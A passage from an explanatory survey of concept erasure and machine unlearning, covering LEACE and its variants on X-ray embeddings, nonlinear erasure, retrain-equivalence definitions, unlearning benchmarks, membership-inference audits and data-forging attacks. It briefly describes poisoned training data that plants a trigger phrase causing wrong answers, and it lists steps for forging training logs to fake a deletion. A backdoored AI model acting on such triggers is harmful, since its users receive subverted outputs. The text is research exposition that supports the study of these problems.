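An attacker may also have information from outside the representation. If a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays (representations of whole images) so that others can learn to detect collapsed lungs, it may well include the diagnoses. In their chest-tube study, He and colleagues therefore separate two ways of inferring that a patient had a tube.

Imputation is guessing from the diagnosis alone. In the 19,237 X-rays, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. He and colleagues measure guesses by AUROC, the probability that a random image with a tube ranks above a random image without one, with ties counting as half. Ranking the images by diagnosis gives

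$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.881 - 0.109) = 0.886.$$

No edit to the embeddings can prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need them. Conditional leakage is any ability the embeddings give the attacker to tell patients with a tube from patients without one when both have the same diagnosis.

The same percentages quantify the conflict between guarding the tube overall and guarding it within each diagnosis. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung averages $g_1$ on images with a collapsed lung and $g_0$ on images without one, whether or not there is a tube. Its averages over images with and without a tube then differ by $0.77(g_1 - g_0)$. Guarding the tube across the whole dataset forces this difference to zero, so the score has the same average with and without a collapsed lung.

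LEACE enforces the overall constraint, but here it mostly impaired the detection of collapsed lungs in patients with tubes. Before the edit, a linear classifier ranked collapsed lungs with a tube above images with neither condition 95% of the time, and collapsed lungs without a tube 89% of the time. After LEACE, these figures were 61% and 81%. The edit had in effect lowered the scores of images with tubes to equalise the averages, so the classifier became worst at recognising collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated.

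He and colleagues propose a different target. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), applies the LEACE formula to two labels at once: tube status among patients with a collapsed lung, and tube status among the rest. It makes the means equal within each diagnosis without removing the overall association. The hospital needs both labels to fit the edit, but can then apply the same map to every image without knowing the diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

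| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

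After LEACE, an attacker who has the diagnosis can still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 among patients who share that diagnosis. A hospital would miss this leak if it only compared the 0.804 that an attacker reaches without the diagnosis to the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, because it would conclude that the embeddings disclose nothing extra. The same comparison would also make TC-LEACE look leakier, at 0.857, because it keeps the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway. Within each diagnosis, the two edits protect about equally well, and TC-LEACE lowers the linear classifier's performance by about a quarter as much.

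Neither edit does much to stop neural networks. The linear attacker does slightly better after TC-LEACE, probably because each fit had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. When He and colleagues fitted the edits on the same images they released, the linear attacker's AUROC within the two diagnoses was 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

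They also tested an older defence for medical images, which estimates the average difference between the embeddings of images with and without a tube and subtracts it from the embeddings of images with one. In all three image models, a neural network's AUROC within diagnoses was 0.066 to 0.142 higher after this subtraction than on unedited embeddings. Much of the average difference comes from the collapsed lungs that accompany the tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, subtracting all of it probably overshoots, so the images with tubes again differ from those without, but in the opposite direction.

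Conditional leakage also persisted in the photographs of celebrities, although most of the 85 pairs of attributes were only weakly correlated. After LEACE, attackers who knew one attribute could still predict the other with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model. They kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing. TC-LEACE reduced the harm to linear classifiers mainly for the strongly correlated pairs. Over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests.

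A linear probe on the fitting data would show an auditor none of this, because equal class means keep the probe at chance whatever else the embeddings contain. On photographs of new people, linear probes did little better than guessing, but small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903 without knowing the other attribute.

### Guarding against nonlinear classifiers

The natural remedy is to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, so that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can beat a constant guess. Training for independence requires a computable measure of dependence, and recent methods use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Covariance with the label detects only linear patterns in the coordinates. HSIC adds up squared covariances over a large set of smooth functions of the coordinates, so it would detect the product in the four-cluster example.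 For suitable sets of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained a series of small networks that each transform the representation to lower its HSIC with the attribute while keeping its HSIC with the original representation high. Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers could predict gender from BERT's representations of biographies with 99.4% accuracy. Their method, Obliviator, reduced the accuracy of the best of ten attackers to roughly the 53.7% achieved by always guessing "man". With the best earlier method, accuracy remained about eight points higher than that.

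On one GPU the whole process took about eight minutes, two thirds of which went on lowering accuracy from 60% to chance. Erasure also does more damage to other information that is correlated with what is being erased, as it did in the X-rays. Akbari and colleagues erased dialect (African-American or Standard American English) from representations of tweets, then tested how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. When both moods had an equal mix of dialects, lowering dialect accuracy to 55% reduced mood accuracy by less than one point. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, lowering dialect accuracy to the same level reduced mood accuracy by more than 14 points, from 72.4% to 57.8%.

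Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found a way to keep more of the useful information. They train an encoder that turns a representation $X$ into a code $Z$, and a decoder that has to rebuild $X$ from $Z$ and the person's gender $C$. The decoder gets gender for free, so keeping it in the code doesn't help, and an HSIC penalty pushes out what remains. Their theorem assumes that $X$ combines $C$ with other content $U$, that $U$ is independent of $C$, and that $X$ determines both. If the code is exactly independent of gender, then

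$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C),$$

where $I$ is Shannon information and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$. Perfect rebuilding makes the last term zero. The code then contains everything in $U$ and nothing about gender, and no other code independent of gender could keep more.

This guarantee applies to codes that meet the conditions, but training may not find such a code. The assumption about $U$ is also unrealistic for biographies, since profession correlates with gender. The measured results are still much better than Obliviator's. When gender accuracy was down to about 56%, a new classifier trained on the codes predicted profession with 74% accuracy. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% at the same level of leakage, or 61% when the method used profession labels during erasure. LEACE lowered profession accuracy by only two points on similar biographies, so guarding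 against nonlinear classifiers now seems to lower it by a few points more than guarding against linear ones.

The loss is much greater for someone who wants to keep running the language model. Later layers can use the vector that LEACE returns, but they can't use the 512-number codes until the decoder turns them back into activations. Simai and colleagues tried this in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, while steering it away from toxic text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the resulting text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without steering did similar damage, so the problem was errors in reconstructing the activations. With 2,048-number codes, perplexity was 10.9.

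The practical evidence that nonlinear erasure has worked is still mostly that attackers fail, and Akbari and colleagues found that this evidence can be badly misleading. In one trial they used a single deeper network as the eraser. Their neural-network attackers scored no better than chance, but a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, predicted the attribute with about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, these did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had survived the erasure, and the networks had at first failed to learn how to extract it. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the highest accuracy from several attackers of both kinds.

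Even a representation that is statistically independent of the tube can reveal it to an attacker who knows the diagnosis. Suppose the diagnosis and the tube are two independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation alone reveals nothing about the tube, but together with the diagnosis it reveals the tube exactly. When the diagnosis and the tube are correlated, He and colleagues proved, any representation that is independent of the tube but informative about the diagnosis must leak information about the tube once the diagnosis is known.

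### The defence of linear erasure

Ravfogel and colleagues note that linear methods became popular because they are tractable and can come with formal guarantees. Defenders of these methods can add that networks encode many features linearly, so a linear edit removes much of what a model uses. The scrubbing experiment supports this for part of speech, since every model did much worse after LEACE removed the linearly encoded information about it. A separate neural network might still have recovered some parts of speech from the scrubbed activations, but that wouldn't mean the model itself could use them.

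This is a good reply for someone who wants to change how a fixed model behaves, but it is weaker for someone who publishes embeddings, because recipients can train any classifier on them. As with the photographs, a small neural network can still find a lot.

The other reply is that a limited but explicit guarantee is better than a broad one that nobody has stated. LEACE has a theorem specifying the classifiers, losses and data it covers. The deeper eraser that Akbari and colleagues tried had no such theorem, and nobody could have known from the neural networks' failure to recover the erased information that a support vector machine would succeed. This argument is persuasive when whoever relies on the guarantee also controls which classifiers run on the representations, as an employer might with its own hiring rule. A hospital that sends embeddings to other institutions doesn't have that control.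 For that case, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within each diagnosis, which they don't provide, or protections outside the representation, such as restricted access and data use agreements.

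## The case for retrain equivalence: the model should be as if it had never seen the data

A patient who withdraws consent for the use of an X-ray wants the hospital's model to be what it would have been if the X-ray had never been in the training data. Hiding one attribute from one family of classifiers would not be enough. Under retrain equivalence, we judge removal by comparing the model with a second model trained on everything except the X-ray.

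At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Yoon and colleagues argued that "machine unlearning" should mean only retrain equivalence. Their main reason is that a retrained model defines both what must be removed and what counts as success. Without one, somebody has to decide these things by policy. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, or whether forgetting Stephen King includes forgetting films based on his novels. A request to remove 500 listed documents requires no such decision, because the right behaviour is whatever a model trained on the other documents would do.

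Supporters of retrain equivalence also argue that training data can leave effects that no question about the data would reveal. Suppose a company trains a model on worked maths solutions that it took from a competitor's model without permission, and the model gets better at maths in general. If the company later has to remove the solutions, it could teach the model to refuse those particular problems. The removal would then look successful on a test made from those problems, but the model would still have its extra skill on new ones. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, so retrain equivalence requires removing it too. The same applies to poisoned data, which attackers plant to cause bad behaviour elsewhere, such as a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appears. The behaviour has to be removed, and it hardly matters whether the model can recite the planted examples.

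### Why lower accuracy on the forget set is not better

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to sort photographs into ten classes and then has to delete 1,000 of the photographs. A model retrained without them still classifies 92% of them correctly, because it has learned what cats and lorries look like from thousands of others. The developer instead edits the original model, which then gets 10% right, the same as random guessing.

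The edited model's 10% accuracy makes it very easy to tell from a retrained one, though 10% would be ideal if the goal were low accuracy. On a randomly chosen deleted photograph, the retrained model is wrong 8% of the time and the edited model 90% of the time, so a single mistake is about eleven times as likely to come from the edited model. Twenty photographs would almost certainly be enough to tell which model is which.

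The low score also harms privacy. The edited model still does well on ordinary photographs it has never seen, so repeated failures on one person's pictures suggest that this person asked for deletion.

The right target for accuracy on the forget set is therefore 92%. A model can reach 92% and still fail the comparison with a retrained model if it gets a different 80 photographs wrong. The retrained model's mistakes would mostly be on unusual pictures, which it could only have got right by memorising them.

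### Exact unlearning and (ε, δ)-unlearning

Developers start training from random weights and show the model its examples in a random order, so two training runs on the same data give different weights. It would therefore make no sense to require the edited model to have the same weights as one particular retrained model. The definitions compare the probability distribution of models that retraining might produce with the distribution of models that training on everything and then unlearning might produce.

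Let $\Theta_R$ be the random weights that result from training on the retain set alone, and $\Theta'$ the random weights that result from unlearning. Exact unlearning means that $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ have the same distribution. Approximate versions allow some distance between them. The most common one, (ε, δ)-unlearning, comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. It requires that for every set $S$ of possible weights,

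$$\begin{aligned}
P(\Theta' \in S) &\le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\Theta_R \in S) + \delta, \\
P(\Theta_R \in S) &\le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\Theta' \in S) + \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

We can think of $S$ as a test that flags some models as suspicious. The definition covers every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Suppose $\delta = 0$ and a test flags 5% of retrained models. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test can flag at most $5\% \times e^{0.1} = 5.5\%$ of unlearned models, so it is almost useless. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is 13.6%, which gives an investigator some evidence but leaves most unlearned models unflagged. For larger values the second inequality matters more. The test passes 95% of retrained models, so it must pass at least $95\% \times e^{-\varepsilon}$ of unlearned ones. At $\varepsilon = 3$ this minimum is 4.7%, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ it is 0.004%, so the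 guarantee is very weak.

The other parameter, δ, allows for rare failures. Suppose a procedure usually retrains the model without the deleted data but, once in every 100 runs on average, returns the original model, which was trained on that data. This procedure satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so anyone who relies on such a guarantee should want δ to be tiny.

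These inequalities concern weights, but researchers can apply the same definition to outputs. Equivalence in weights implies equivalence in outputs with the same ε and δ, because any test on a model's answers is also a test on the weights that produce them. The converse is false. For example, someone could add a spare unit to a retrained model, store Aidan Li's birth year in it, and set all its outgoing connections to zero. The model would answer every prompt exactly as before, but anyone with the weights could read "1965" from the unit.

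Whether two models' outputs are equivalent also depends on which outputs are compared. Yoon and colleagues note that the comparison requires choosing prompts and a rule for turning probabilities into text. For example, two models can give the same answers to questions about invented authors but different answers to all other questions.

### Comparing answers with a retrained model

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU, their collection of 200 invented authors, so that such a comparison would take little compute. They fine-tune one model on all the authors and a second, the reference, on only those in the retain set. They then ask both models about the deleted authors and compare how strongly each favours the true answers.

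For each question $q$, they take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a$ in the same format. One right answer is that Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones has "romance" instead. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

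where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents give the typical probability per token, so that long answers don't lose merely by being long. A ratio of 0.5 means that the wrong answers are on average half as probable as the right one, and a ratio near 1 means that the model has no preference. They use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have made the original wording especially probable.

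Each model yields one ratio per question. Maini and colleagues compare the two collections of ratios with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic $D$ is the largest difference, over all thresholds $t$, between the two models' shares of ratios below $t$. The test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. This p-value is the "forget quality", and higher is better.

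None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried raised the p-value above 0.05, even when removing only two authors. With larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values but were no longer usable. One edited model, when asked about an author's future plans, ended its answer with "running running running".

A high p-value only means the test found no clear difference, and a small test finds few differences. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates the p-value as $2\exp(-nD^2)$, where $n$ is the number of questions. Suppose the difference $D$ is 0.2. With two deleted authors there are 40 questions, and the p-value is about 0.40, which looks like excellent forgetting. With 20 deleted authors there are 400 questions, and the same difference gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. A developer therefore can't compare forget quality between forget sets of different sizes, and a pass on a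 small set is weak evidence.

The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so the two sets of ratios can match even if the edited model favours the truth about one author and the retrained model favours the truth about another. According to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), forget quality also changes a great deal depending on whether researchers score the original answers or the paraphrases.

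### Guessing whether the model saw an example

Another way to compare a model with a retrained one is to run a membership inference attack, in which someone who has an example tries to work out whether it was in the training data. Models usually give higher probability to text they were trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests membership. For a medical model, a successful attack is a serious leak, since membership alone may reveal that a patient has a particular disease.

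Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built such an attack into a benchmark. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on BBC news articles published after August 2023, and treated some of them as the forget set. They scored each article by the probabilities that the model gives to its least predictable words, so that familiar articles get low scores. Then they computed the AUROC, here the chance that an article from the forget set scores higher than one the model never saw. Their privacy score is

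$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{edited}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The attack's AUROC on the retrained model was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Dividing by this value partly corrects for ordinary differences between the two groups of articles. A score of zero means that the attack does equally well on the edited and retrained models. Negative scores mean that the deleted articles still look like training data, and positive scores mean that they look even less like training data than articles the model has never seen.

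The table gives some of the results, with PrivLeak as a percentage. The other columns show how much of the true text the model's output contains, on a scale from 0 to 100. The method in the last row adds a penalty for differing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

| | Continuing deleted articles | Questions on deleted articles | Questions on kept articles | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
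| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never read, because answers often share words with the question or follow from general knowledge. An edited model that scores zero therefore does worse than one that never saw the articles. Gradient difference scores 31.0, very close to the retrained model, but its PrivLeak of 108.1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. The edited model assigns the deleted articles such low probability that an attacker can pick them out almost perfectly.

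Gradient ascent nearly passes the privacy test because it destroyed the model. The model could no longer answer questions about anything, so the deleted articles didn't stand out. PrivLeak is therefore useful only alongside a comparison on the retain set. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that the attack's results can vary widely with the choice of articles.

A single score for the whole forget set can hide people who are badly exposed. Models memorise unusual examples much more than typical ones, and most examples in a random sample are typical. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, therefore deliberately choose vulnerable examples and attack them one at a time. They train many models, some that learned and then unlearned a given example and others trained without it, and record how each group responds to that example. They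 then check which group the target model resembles.

They report how many unlearned examples the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of examples that were never in the training data. The attack identified up to 54% of selected seven-word sequences from Wikipedia text that a method based on gradient ascent had removed. If the method had satisfied the formal definition with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the attack could have identified at most about 7%. That limit is 1% times $e^{2}$, rather than $e$, because both groups of models have been through the unlearning procedure and each may differ from retraining by a factor of $e$.

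Naderloui and colleagues run a second attack, in which the evaluator has retrained models and tries to tell their outputs from those of unlearned models. They report the two results separately because an edited model might give no sign that an example was in its training data and still behave differently from a retrained model. Most of the methods they tested produced models that were easy to tell from retrained ones.

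An attack may fail because it was the wrong attack. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, point out that the usual attack trains a classifier to separate training examples from unseen ones, then applies it to unlearned examples, which may resemble neither. Gradient ascent can push an example far past the unseen ones. The classifier labels anything unfamiliar as unseen, so the unlearning appears to have succeeded. *SMI* proposes estimating what mixture of trained and unseen examples the forget set most resembles. This avoids training an attacker, but an example that lies beyond both groups doesn't fit any mixture of them, and the estimate doesn't use a retrained model.

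### An audit of certified algorithms

Certified unlearning algorithms come with a proof that they achieve a stated ε and δ. Most of the methods developers use, including gradient ascent, have no such proof. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) presents a test that can expose false claims of unlearning, with or without a proof.

They set aside 4,500 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as candidates for deletion. In each run, they choose half of the candidates at random, train a model on that half and the retain set, and then use the algorithm to delete the chosen half. An auditor who sees only the final model guesses which images were in that half. If the deletion were perfect, the auditor could do no better than chance, because every choice would lead to the same result as training on the retain set alone.

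The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε at 95% confidence, and more correct guesses give a higher bound. As in the attack on single examples, the auditor compares unlearned models with each other, so the calculation bounds 2ε and then halves the result.

For methods without a proof, the lower bounds on ε were usually large. ε was at least 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by further training on the retain set, and at least 81.5 for further training alone. A simple accuracy check would not have revealed this, because after gradient ascent the model got 59% of the deleted images right, close to the 54% for new images.

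An ε of 80 applies to the forget set as a whole, where small leaks from thousands of images add up, so it doesn't mean that each person in the set is completely exposed. The auditor had to guess on 3,000 images, and by the paper's formula, a bound of 80 requires only about two thirds of those guesses to be right, though that is still far from equivalence. Results also depend on the task. On a small model trained to predict Shakespeare's text, gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17.

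The highest bound, 142.5, belonged to a method with a proof. This method estimates how the deleted images shifted the weights, reverses the shift in one step and adds random noise. The proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights, which is false for neural networks. More noise fixed the leak but ruined the model:

| Noise added to each weight | Lower bound on ε | Accuracy on new images |
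|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 19% |

The audit also covered two certified algorithms whose proofs do apply to neural networks. Model clipping repeatedly shrinks the weights towards zero and adds noise while training on the retain set, then finishes with ordinary training. Shrinking limits how far apart two models can be, and the noise masks the remaining difference. Rewind-to-delete goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model, trains it on the retain set and then adds noise. The bounds were about zero for model clipping and very small for rewind-to-delete.

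This result supports the certificates but doesn't prove them, because a lower bound of zero means only that this auditor found nothing. Sarmasarkar and colleagues had to group the images into six large batches to get any signal from noisy models. With so few batches, even ten perfect runs would establish a lower bound on ε of only about 4. They tested model clipping with a certified ε as high as 100,000, which is too weak a claim for this audit to refute.

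Rewind-to-delete had a more basic problem. Its guarantee requires every training step to use the whole dataset, and the original model trained this way reached only about 4% accuracy. It had learned so little from any image that it could reveal little about the deleted ones.

The formal definition in the audit doesn't rule this out. It requires the edited model to resemble the output of some procedure that uses only the retain set, but that procedure doesn't have to be ordinary training. An algorithm that discards the model and returns random weights would satisfy it with $\varepsilon = 0$. The certificate protects the people in the forget set, but a developer has to check separately that the model is still useful. The definition that Yoon and colleagues defend is stricter because it compares the edited model with the result of the developer's actual training procedure.

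### Untraining and unlearning

So far the forget set has contained everything that should be removed, but in safety work it is usually only a sample. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to help make bombs might collect 100 documents about bombs, while the training data contain thousands more. A model retrained without those 100 documents would still be able to help.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using one word for two problems. In their terms, untraining removes the influence of the examples the developer supplies, called the forget set, while unlearning removes the whole behaviour or concept those examples represent. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the examples of the behaviour or concept in $D$. Untraining should give a model indistinguishable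 from one trained on $D$ without $S$. Unlearning should give a model indistinguishable from one trained on $D$ without $S^{\text{full}}$, even though the developer supplies only $S$.

A dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the remaining data contain several more circles but few other stars. After untraining, the model still recognises the two deleted circles, because it learned about circles from the others, but it no longer recognises the deleted star. After unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars.

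How much untraining changes a model therefore depends on how much the model had memorised. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a score due to Feldman (2020). For an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{f \sim A(D)}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right] - P_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right],$$

where $A(D)$ stands for the models that training on $D$ might produce. An ordinary picture of a cat has a score near zero, since a model would recognise it anyway. A picture of a cat with the label "chair" has a high score, because only a model that has seen this picture would call it a chair. An example can also affect predictions about other examples, which they call cross-influence.

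If training on the forget set had little effect on the model's performance on those examples or on others, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged. If the examples have high memorisation scores but little cross-influence, the untrained model should fail only on them. If both are high, it should get worse at other things too. Unlearning the behaviour would require a large change in all three cases, if the model had learned it.

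Membership inference suits untraining, because it checks for traces of particular examples, but it is a poor test of unlearning. Even if an attacker cannot tell that the 100 bomb documents were in the training data, the model may still give perfect instructions that it learned from other documents.

It also explains some apparent failures. Goel and colleagues showed in 2024 that methods that work when developers have found all the corrupted examples in a dataset can fail badly when developers have found only some. Other researchers complained that after negative preference optimization, a model no longer produces the exact text it was meant to forget but still paraphrases it. Triantafillou and colleagues reply that the method may have been built for untraining, in which case nobody should have expected it to generalise.

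Confusingly, Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues want to call "machine unlearning". The two groups also disagree about removing dangerous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues treat it as a matter of policy that should go by another name, such as suppression or editing. Triantafillou and colleagues give it its own retrained reference, a model trained without any example of the behaviour. This seems right when a developer can filter the training data, because a model trained on the filtered data then shows what success would look like.

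But somebody still has to decide which documents belong in $S^{\text{full}}$, including whether an ordinary chemistry textbook counts as an example of bomb-making. Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid this policy question, and retraining a model can't settle it. For some abilities there may be no sensible answer. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, which an image model could learn from almost any photograph.

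### Objections to the retrained reference

Critics can object that a retrained model may not do what anyone wants. It may invent an answer about a person whose data was deleted instead of indicating that it lacks the information, or it may answer correctly because the same fact appears in a document that nobody asked to delete. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that deletion was never meant to guarantee either a correct answer or no answer. If Aidan Li's birth year also appears in a document that the developer may lawfully use, a model retrained without the deleted document should still be able to give it.

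That is a good reply to someone who objects to the use of their data, but someone who needs the fact itself to stay secret will have to ask for something else, such as a model that refuses to answer.

The more practical objection is the amount of compute that retraining takes. TOFU and MUSE can include a retrained model only because the deleted data entered during a short round of fine-tuning. Where full retraining would take too much compute, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute and stating what it is, for example a copy saved before the model saw the data, or a smaller model trained both with and without it. In the slides for their conference presentation, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), they also concede that nobody can check indistinguishability directly. Xu and Strohmer observe in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*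 (2025) that an auditor would have to compare the edited model with a retrained model, which is random and in most cases does not exist.

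## Whether retrain equivalence can be reached or verified

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can't determine whether data are gone by comparing an edited model with a retrained one. A developer could leave the original model unchanged and still show that training without the deleted data might have produced it.

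### The same weights from different data

Each training step depends on the data only through the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Different examples can have the same gradient. For instance, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$ from the input $x$, with squared error as the loss. The gradient for an example $(x, y)$ is $2x(wx - y)$. At $w = 1$, the gradient is 2 for both $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1.5)$, so a training step on either example moves the weight by the same amount.

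Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of examples, which makes near matches easier to find. If the gradients of single examples have total variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ random examples has an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2/b$ from the average over all the data. Large batches therefore move the weights in much the same way. Thudi and colleagues proved that the probability that other data could replace the original batches approaches 1 as the batches grow, however small the permitted error.

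A dishonest developer could use this to fake a deletion:

1. The developer trains on all the data and keeps a log of the weights and the batch at every step.
2. When someone asks for the deletion of an example, the developer finds every step whose batch contained it.
3. For each of these steps, the developer searches the remaining data for a batch that would have moved the weights almost identically, and writes that batch into the log instead.
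4. The log now describes a training run that never used the example but ends at the original weights. A verifier who recomputes each step gets the logged weights, up to a small error, and accepts the log.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they drew random batches of 1,000 other images and kept the batch that brought the network closest to the logged weights. The resulting weights were about $10^{-6}$ away from the logged ones. When they could draw on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error was still below $10^{-4}$.

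So if a model counts as unlearned whenever training without the example could have produced its weights, the developer can meet the definition without doing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning only makes sense as a property of the procedure the developer uses, and that someone outside the company has to audit that procedure.

But (ε, δ)-unlearning requires more than this, because it compares how often unlearning and retraining produce given weights. Suppose the training data include a picture of a cat labeled "chair", and that 90% of models trained on the picture call it a chair, but only 2% of models retrained without it do. If the developer returns the original model unchanged, then with δ = 0, ε must be at least $\ln(0.90/0.02) \approx 3.8$. This is true even if some unusual retraining run could have produced the same weights.

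Thudi and colleagues try to extend their argument to distributions by pointing out that the developer could change how often each batch comes up in retraining, favouring the substitutes until the two distributions match. However, to know which batches to favour, the developer first has to compute what the deleted example did to the weights, so this "retraining" still uses the example. It therefore doesn't meet the definition that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audit, in which the reference procedure gets only the retain set and the same procedure has to work for every possible forget set.

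The forging argument therefore fails against the distributional definition, but its practical conclusion still holds, because an auditor cannot confirm from a single model that the procedure behind it meets the definition. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, measuring success under that definition means estimating how close two distributions are. An auditor with one model has only one sample from one of them. The auditor still has good reason to be suspicious if the model calls the cat a chair, since this is 45 times as likely without the deletion.

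### How well forgeries hold up

Forging is also harder than the experiment with digits suggests. In the one-weight model, a step of 0.1 times the gradient takes $w$ from 1 to 0.8. At 0.8, the gradients of the two examples are 1.6 and 0.4, so they no longer match. Training normally uses every example once per pass through the data, so the forger has to find a new substitute on each pass.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how closely a forged training step has to match the original to escape detection. Even an honest step doesn't reproduce exactly, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. For the kind of digit network that Thudi and colleagues used, this honest error was about $10^{-8}$ on the same model of processor. When the forger had to replace a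 whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, except with one low-precision number format, where it was about 100 times. When the forger had to replace only one example in a batch, the forging error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, and was largest when the model still fitted the example badly, as it does early in training. A verifier who knows the honest error can therefore catch the existing attacks.

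The verifier may not know which hardware the developer used, though. When Suliman and colleagues recomputed steps on a different processor, the error for honest training steps rose to as much as $10^{-6}$. A threshold of $10^{-8}$ would therefore reject an honest developer who had used other hardware, but a threshold of $10^{-6}$ is about as large as the errors Thudi and colleagues achieved.

Forgers could seek a closer match by inventing examples instead of searching real ones. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that examples whose gradients match a given gradient within a small tolerance are extremely rare. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume they occupy shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance. A precise forgery therefore needs very atypical examples, which an auditor could detect by comparing the logged batches with ordinary data.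 All these defences require the log and the training data, so they don't help members of the public who see only the weights.

### The same training in a different order

An honest developer may also be unable to reach retrain equivalence. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what they call local methods, which use only gradients on the forget set. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) are local when the developer doesn't add a retain-set loss. Language models are trained in several stages, such as on general text, instructions and refusals, and a local method works without any record of the order of those stages.

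Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples, where many different weights fit the data equally well. There are two datasets, A and B. Training on a dataset $(X, y)$ minimises

$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2,$$

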